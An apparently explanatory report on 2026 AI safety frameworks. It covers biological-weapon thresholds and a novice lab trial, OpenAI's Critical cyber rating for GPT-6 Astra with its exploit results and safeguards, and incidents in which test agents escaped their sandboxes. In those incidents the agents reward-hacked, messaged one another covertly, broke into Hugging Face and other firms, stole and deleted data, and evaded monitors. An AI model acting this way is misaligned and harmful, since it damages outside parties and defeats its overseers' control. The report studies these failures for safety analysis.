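Anthropic has since become more confident that its models pass the lower threshold and less confident that they fall short of the higher one. In 2026 it began releasing some of its most capable models in two forms. Fable versions have extra safeguards and are available to the public, while Mythos versions are limited to vetted users. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but called the latter "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly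 help well-resourced attackers.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but again judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold, CB-2. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model at the lower threshold too. In November Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

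Judgments about CB-2 depend mainly on what human testers think of the models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examined the public evidence, found that most of Anthropic's case consisted of the model's failures in sessions with expert and non-expert testers. The model had not shown strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. These failures are relevant because CB-2 is about replacing a rare specialist, but they are hard to measure, and other testers might get more out of the same model.

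Anthropic has acted before reaching a firm finding. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that the company introduced protections against both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it judged that they met only CB-1. The essay proposes keeping the two thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. This would help outsiders check decisions that Anthropic already makes case by case.

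Experts are also harder to guard against than novices, because their requests look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A classifier strict enough to block a weapons scientist's questions about such toxins might also block questions from researchers developing similar drugs.

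Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon covers some of the same difficulties. Google assessed the model separately against its CCL and TCL for CBRN and brought in outside testers. It also considered whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which would make a low score meaningless.

### The trial of 153 novices

Almost all of this evidence comes from written work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off.

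The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which procedures and materials to use. The five tasks represented skills involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The researchers' main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

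| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. That difference became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session.

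The trial was too small to settle whether AI gives moderate help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

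The chat records suggest why the models did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong when participants tried to assemble DNA. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the view that beginners learn some laboratory skills best by watching.

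These results are directly relevant to Anthropic's decision, because Opus 4 was one of the models the participants could use. For the three core tasks together, the top of the plausible range was 2.35 times, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic graded plans for a whole weapons project, while Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the work. Even so, the trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The decision was still reasonable, since Anthropic had to make it nine months before the results came out.

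### What a trial of 2025 models can show about later ones

Finding little or no effect in one generation of models is weak evidence about the next. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own uplift trial, in which people with language models wrote no better attack plans than people with only the internet. By 2025, Opus 4 more than doubled scores in Anthropic's trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

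Their trial also provides very little evidence about CB-2, because none of the participants was an expert or was trying to design anything new. A model that is of little use to a student learning to grow cells could still be very useful to a team that already knows how.

The gap between written tests and laboratory work is more likely to persist in newer models. In 2025 the models beat experts on written questions about laboratory problems, yet gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. A higher score on the same kind of test would therefore be poor evidence that a 2026 model gives novices much more practical help. Future trials can also use the internet-only group as a baseline. If researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos 5.2 and 30 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, they could compare that with the 7 percent who completed them without AI in 2025.

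Anthropic had responded to doubts about laboratory skill in September 2025, five months before these results appeared. In its own eight-person trial in 2024, it had seen no benefit from AI, but all the participants had done surprisingly well at basic laboratory work. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought. The larger trial, which Anthropic helped to fund through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, only partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but very few people in either group could do all the tasks.

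Anthropic's broader argument is that an AI-assisted biological attack is unlikely but potentially catastrophic, so even a small increase in the number of capable attackers could matter, whether or not AI helps most novices. It is uncertain how much such an increase would matter, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

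## Cyberattacks: OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, the higher of the two capability thresholds in its framework. On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released Astra on September 3, withholding the most advanced hacking abilities from most users.

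AI developers agree much less about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, Google has one, and Anthropic has none, although Anthropic has withheld some of its models from the public because of their hacking ability.

### What Critical means and how Astra reached it

Attackers usually break into computers through flaws in software. The most valuable are zero-day flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a flaw. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

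- The model can find zero-day flaws and build working exploits of every severity for many hardened, real-world critical systems, with no human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets.

A "hardened" system has extra defenses against attack. OpenAI released its first model at the lower cyber threshold, High, in February 2026, about seven months before it rated Astra Critical.

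Astra's results improved sharply over a few days of internal testing. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating and announced this first warning the next day.

Some of the evidence for the final rating came from ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and tries to build an exploit. Astra scored 100 percent, even at its lowest reasoning setting. The scoring is generous because a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely.

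OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination might have inflated the score, since Astra could have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

OpenAI therefore built its own version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, while producing much less text. It also found and used two zero-day flaws that were not part of the test.

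Astra was far from perfect on other tests. It scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges and gives no credit for partial progress, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also tested Astra and Sol on 22 software components like those in its internal systems. Astra broke into ten, and Sol broke into one.

The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public release's defenses. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started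 from an ordinary user's account and took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and has not named the products.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a similar improvement but a lower limit to Astra's abilities. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. It completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, while Sol completed six, and each success cost about a third as much. However, Irregular never saw Astra break into a fully hardened target, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges.

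These results leave some doubt about whether Astra meets the first condition. The rule requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts described success against only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's result is also evidence that Astra doesn't meet the condition if it is read strictly. But browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in wide use, and Astra broke into them in hours or days with almost no human help. OpenAI had good reason to apply the rating without waiting for more successful attacks.

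### The protections and who gets full access

OpenAI planned for severe harm both from malicious people using Astra to attack others and from Astra attacking someone without authorization. The company considered three catastrophic outcomes in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

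Astra's training to refuse is the first layer of protection against malicious users. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap probably reflects the tests' design. OpenAI says AI attackers wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to get past earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes Astra's score more credible.

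OpenAI needs the other layers because a refusal rate of 91.5 percent would be weak protection by itself. Attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a single answer is rarely enough for a major attack.

Those layers include classifiers that check conversations as they happen and can block an answer. OpenAI also applies a stricter version of Astra's refusal training to accounts it considers risky, and examines more of their activity together, since an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. Four outside companies searched for jailbreaks that would unlock prohibited help without making the model less capable, and found none. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced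 help with exploits, and the company added protections against them and continued testing.

OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions to guard against unauthorized behavior, and can stop a task automatically. The monitor runs while the model works, so some harm could occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to, and that it controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does.

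OpenAI's most effective protection against misuse may be its limits on access. The public version of Astra helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems, but at launch it did not create exploits. OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted security workers through Daybreak Blue, a program that requires extra account security.

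| Share of requests Astra completed in OpenAI's tests | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to show that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorized mock attacks on a system | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The table also shows how the restriction hinders legitimate security work. Security teams build test exploits to find out which flaws to fix first, and the standard version is almost useless for this. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI accepted that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt tasks that had nothing to do with security, and said there would be more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

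### Released two days after the rating

OpenAI's most serious rating, Critical, seems to have little force if the company can announce it on a Tuesday and release the model on Thursday, though the name alone might suggest that such a model would not be released. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, built the safeguards and decided that they were good enough.

OpenAI says its framework has always allowed the release of a model rated Critical once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It concluded that Astra's safeguards did so. It also said it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Some of that delay followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

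This answers most of the complaint about timing. OpenAI had treated Astra as possibly Critical since August 7, so it had almost four weeks to work on the safeguards before the release. The public version was also much more restricted than the one that broke into a browser. An ordinary user would have to get past the refusals and the classifiers to use the abilities that led to Astra's rating.

The complaint about who decides is harder to answer. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the phrase still depends on judgment. Outsiders can see that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the jailbreak requests, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if the figure had been 80 percent. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report because the details could help attackers.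 That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public having to trust the company on whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough, which was the most important question for the release.

### Why cyber is the most disputed kind of misuse

Cyberattacks are worth tracking because a model can do some of a skilled attacker's work at any hour and in many copies at once. Millions of computers run the same software, so one good exploit can do damage in many places.

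Most of the disagreement arises because attackers and defenders need the same skill. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and a test exploit built by a bank's security team may look identical to one built by a thief. A developer that blocks this work therefore also blocks some defenders. Biology has a similar problem, but far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens for their daily work than need to test software for flaws.

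Harm from cyberattacks is also easier to reverse than harm from a pandemic. A company can restore its files from a backup, and a bank can refund its customers. But an attack that shuts down a hospital or cuts off power in winter can kill people, and nobody can undo the theft of a state secret or a medical record.

The third source of disagreement is that software companies can automate defense. A company can run a model like Astra on its own code and fix the flaws before releasing the software. In the long run this could favor defenders, because they have the source code and can search it first. In the short run attackers have an advantage, because a flaw has to be fixed on every machine to keep them out. Programs like Daybreak Blue try to help defenders through this period by giving them the strongest tools early. How much they help depends on how soon attackers can get an equally capable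 model elsewhere.

Google uses these arguments to limit how much security it recommends. For models that reach its cyber threshold, it recommends weight protection that should withstand insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but argues that stronger protection is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defense and "social adaptation" could limit the damage after a theft.

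Google recommends the same level of security for models that help with biological weapons, even though it doesn't count on strong defenders there as it does in cyber. It says that biological defenses can be hard to build, so a theft could do great damage, but that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft.

The cyber argument is reasonable for a model that makes ordinary attacks easier, since defenders can use similar models to keep up. It is less convincing for a model that finds zero-day flaws in hardened systems. A state that stole the weights could search for flaws without any monitoring, and defenders would not know which ones it had found. They would have to find the same flaws independently and install fixes before the state used them. OpenAI did tighten security for Astra by encrypting saved copies of the model and restricting access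 to them.

The two companies' thresholds are also about different things:

| | Threshold | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model meets either of the two conditions on zero-day exploits and new attack strategies | Safeguards during development and before release |
| Google, Critical Capability Level (CCL) | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | An approved safety case before wide release, and a recommended level of security |
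| Anthropic | None | No cyber-specific requirement in its policy |

OpenAI bases its threshold on what a model can do, while Google bases its threshold on how much harm a model would add. A model that gave thousands of mediocre criminals slightly better tools could reach Google's threshold even if it couldn't find any zero-day flaws. Astra's browser attack is strong evidence under OpenAI's threshold. Google's threshold is closer to what people fear but harder to test, because an assessor would still have to estimate who would use such an ability and how much damage they would do.

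Google has only one cyber threshold, so it has no equivalent of the step from High to Critical that OpenAI's models took between February and September. It added a lower tier for CBRN weapons in April 2026 but has none for cyber. In October, Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the cyber threshold and brought in outside testers. It separately tested the model's cyber safeguards, including their resistance to jailbreaks.

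### Anthropic restricts cyber models without a threshold

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has four capability thresholds, none of them for cyber operations. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one is for automated research. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that in October 2024 the company was still saying that cyber operations "require significant investigation".

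The July policy gives no reason specific to cyber. Its closest explanation is its general focus on existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, likewise covers only a few "particularly salient" catastrophic risks. One reason it gives for including sabotage by AI is that the potential impact is close to that of the company's top concerns. A cyberattack that cost billions but left society able to recover might not meet that standard.

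The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the reasoning in much the same way, as an argument that cyber is "insufficiently catastrophic on its own". He still finds the omission "odd, even now", and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the danger in practice. Anthropic's threat model for sabotage does include cyber ability, because a model working inside an AI company or a government might plant security flaws and exploit them. But that threat model only covers harm the model does by itself, not attacks by criminals or states using a model.

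In practice Anthropic has restricted its most capable cyber models anyway. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on the company's second risk report, tests before release showed that Claude Mythos 5 was a large advance in offensive cyber ability. Anthropic published the evidence and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. It gave Mythos 5 only to invited participants. It released Fable 5, which has the same weights, to the public once that model's broader classifiers were ready.

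Anthropic is also moving toward keeping customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models. A cyberattack can consist of many requests that each look harmless, so the company wants to examine them together. It says it has already caught several attacks this way, including some in which criminals had taken over a customer's account. Customers who have had agreements that Anthropic keep none of their data will lose some privacy under the new rule.

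Anthropic's restrictions closely resemble OpenAI's. Both companies gave the public a limited version of a powerful model and reserved the dangerous abilities for vetted users. OpenAI did so after a formal Critical rating, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the threshold made less difference to users than one might expect.

The formal threshold made more difference to accountability. OpenAI had published its conditions in advance, so outsiders could compare them with Astra's results and ask whether the company had acted in time. OpenAI also had to protect Astra during development, before there was a product to restrict. Anthropic can respond more flexibly, but outsiders have no cyber rule to hold it to. The same commentary finds that offensive cyber ability led to more changes in the August risk report than anything else, although the report has no chapter on it and gives it no risk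 rating. That is a good argument for adding a cyber threshold.

The commentary also questions how much the restrictions achieve, arguing that the openly available model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, Anthropic is mainly making attacks less convenient, and defenders have less time to use their early access than the company hoped.

### Whether the feared harm has appeared

In 2026 tests, Astra found software flaws that real attackers could have used. In Irregular's tests, according to OpenAI, the model exploited zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let an attacker read and change any data in a widely used database system without logging in. In OpenAI's own test on 22 software components, all but one of the flaws were also zero-days.

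These results show what attackers could do with a model like Astra, but they don't measure damage. The testers worked in isolated environments and are reporting the flaws to the software's makers. Each repair leaves attackers one fewer flaw to use, and Google's argument depends on repairs happening quickly enough to make up for stolen capabilities.

Attackers have already used less advanced models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. These cases predate Astra's release, so they can't show what attackers have done with stronger models since. Anthropic thinks commentators pay too much attention to AI that develops exploits in large numbers. It sees a greater danger in AI that helps criminals throughout an attack, letting them work faster, reach more targets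 and spend less.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched a year of real attacks involving Anthropic's models to a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. The patterns also cast doubt on the common assumption that you can judge how dangerous an attacker is by their sophistication or the number of techniques they use.

OpenAI's Critical conditions concern the sophistication of attacks, covering zero-day flaws, hardened targets and new strategies. The misuse that Anthropic describes is closer to OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns the volume of attacks and which OpenAI's models had reached by February. A model can therefore fall well short of Critical and still help many ordinary criminals.

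## Autonomy: the 2026 test incidents and the move from self-replication to misalignment

During tests in 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the computer systems of real outside organizations that nobody had asked them to attack. These are the clearest public examples so far of the danger that frameworks call autonomy, in which a model does harm without a malicious user.

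The first frameworks described the autonomy risk as a model that would copy itself onto rented computers, earn money to pay for them and avoid being shut down. The models in the 2026 incidents were instead trying to pass a test. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all moved away from their self-replication thresholds by then, but the measures that replaced them did not alert any of the three companies to the break-ins.

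### The break-ins

OpenAI's incident was the largest, and it began in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it mainly involved an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Many copies of the model were working as agents, taking actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. OpenAI had given many of these agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. In May they found ways to reach the internet and each other, and began leaving messages in shared internal software. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who later had to respond did not know about the messages.

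In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages. Cybersecurity tests then resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. On July 11 they began running commands on servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They spread through its systems, took a limited amount of private data, and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI worked out that its own models had carried it out.

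The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI later ran on Astra. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 percent were from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but had read that the grader would also check how they got it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort could not have raised their scores.

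Some agents refused to join, and one wrote in its reasoning that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical". Another agent recognized that running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had paused took this as authorization and continued.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and the company found a fourth in August. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In its September assessment, Anthropic described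 what the models did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
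- An internal research model decided that it was on a full replica of the internet and broke into outside accounts. It stopped when it realized that the systems were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on August 4, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Meta disclosed the same month that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Google's case became public in September, when The Indian Express reported it in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. OpenAI also described another case a day before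 it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, in which a pre-release model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Faulty environments or misaligned models

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company. Anthropic first gave a similar explanation. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures and thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. By September it had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

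Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments in which it restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and altered the evidence the model saw. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

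Anthropic now classifies the incidents as two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and a reckless model is willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened without the open internet connection. But Meta's explanation resembles the one that Anthropic abandoned after two months of closer study, which is reason for caution.

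OpenAI called its models' actions misaligned and identified four patterns behind them. The agents cheated to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. They persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also blamed itself for running the tests without protections that it uses on released products. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, independently investigated the models' behavior and published their report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to investigate its own incidents.

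### The pauses

OpenAI stopped some research work immediately after the incident and resumed individual jobs as it secured them. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold.

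*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made during this time were insufficient. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run instead reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

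This second escape did much less harm than the first, but it tested OpenAI's new approach more directly, because the company had by then written a safety case for the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

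Anthropic also paused some work. In mid-August, it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also suspended outside cyber tests of those models and, briefly, its own.

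### How the definition changed

All three companies' first frameworks drew on METR's idea of autonomous replication and adaptation. The companies later dropped or demoted their thresholds for it at different times and replaced them with different things.

| | First framework | Intermediate step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model autonomy, which included surviving and replicating without help (2023) | Self-replication and long-range autonomy become Research Categories (April 2025) | A broader framework promised |
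| Google DeepMind | Renting hardware and running copies of itself, at a person's direction (2024) | Instrumental reasoning (February 2025) | A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness |
| Anthropic | Tasks chosen as simpler precursors to survival and replication (2023) | A checkpoint that leads to more testing (October 2024) | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings |

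OpenAI's 2025 framework split up the old autonomy category. AI research kept its own High and Critical thresholds. Self-replication became a Research Category, OpenAI's label for dangers it studies but does not think meet its conditions for close tracking. So did long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), undermining safeguards, and deliberately doing badly on tests. Research Categories have no High or Critical threshold, so nothing a model does in one of them automatically requires stronger protection.

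OpenAI also defined self-replication narrowly. The category covers a model that survives, resists shutdown and gathers resources, but only where the severe harm does not depend on an ability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. This avoids counting the same danger twice. However, a model would probably need to hack to spread, and OpenAI tracks hacking under cyber, so it is hard to think of a realistic case of self-replication that the category would still cover.

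In February 2025 Google dropped its 2024 autonomy threshold, which had treated autonomy as a form of misuse, and addressed models that might deliberately work against human control. It set two levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would help reach a goal. At the first level, a model would understand its situation and be able to avoid basic oversight well enough that, without extra protections, Google could not rule out the model undermining human control. At the second level, this would be true even if an automated monitor were reading the model's written reasoning.

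Google's current TCL is close to the first of those levels, but Google has renamed it after the two abilities it depends on, situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get around oversight). Between 2024 and 2026, Google's focus shifted from a tool that criminals might set loose to a system that might deceive its own developer.

Anthropic also moved away from self-replication in October 2024, when it replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint. The checkpoint was a level of general skill at software tasks that would lead to further testing but not require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's current threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that can reach sensitive assets. Whether a model meets it depends partly on the model and partly on its job. The same model could meet it when helping to train its successor but not when answering customers' questions about refunds.

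Some of the models' behavior in the 2026 incidents resembled parts of the earlier self-replication scenario. Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency because it needed a phone number to register an email address. OpenAI's agents gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group, beyond what their own tasks required. But neither company reported a model that copied itself to outside computers to keep running, or that tried to earn money there to fund its own operation. Developers were right to stop treating self-replication as the main danger, since models did serious unauthorized damage without it.

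### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do if someone tries hard to get it to, while a propensity is what it tends to do unasked. In a clear example of capability, testers in April 2026 told an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated environment, and it succeeded (Fortune, 2026). The summer's incidents were about propensity, because the testers had told the models to attack one target and the models attacked a different one.

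Capability thresholds suit misuse, because developers can weaken a model's refusals and improve its tools to find the most that a criminal could get from it. A model's propensity is much harder to measure this way, because changing the setup changes the propensity itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise the infrastructure around it while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT. Neither rate is the model's true propensity, because the first applies to an unprotected research environment and the second to a consumer product.

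More capable models do not reliably behave worse, either. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Developers expect each generation of models to approach and eventually cross a capability threshold, but a propensity for harmful behavior can fall as well as rise, and can differ between two versions of the same model.

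Training strongly affects this behavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to its real incidents. During a month-long freeze in the spring, it had flagged problems such as cheating and broken tasks in more than a tenth of the environments it was using.

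Bad behavior may also be too rare to show up in an ordinary test. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. If that rate applied everywhere, a tester who looked at 1,000 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one break-in. The rate was presumably higher among runs that had an internet connection, but a developer doesn't know in advance which of its environments are faulty.

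Models may also notice that they are in a test. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This could mean that the newer models would behave well in a real system, or that they have the same bias as Mythos 5 and happened to be right this time. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

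A model's propensities can make its capabilities hard to measure. METR tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself, but the model attempted to cheat so often that METR could not be confident in the result.

Capability thresholds can still help to decide when propensity matters. A model that can't break into anything is safe to test in a badly sealed environment, however reckless it is. This is roughly the logic of Google's TCL, which uses stealth and situational awareness to identify models whose intentions Google can no longer take on trust. But the 2026 models needed very little stealth. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done. OpenAI's agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were attacking Hugging Face, and they got as far as they did because nobody was reading it.

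### Rules for release and accidents in testing

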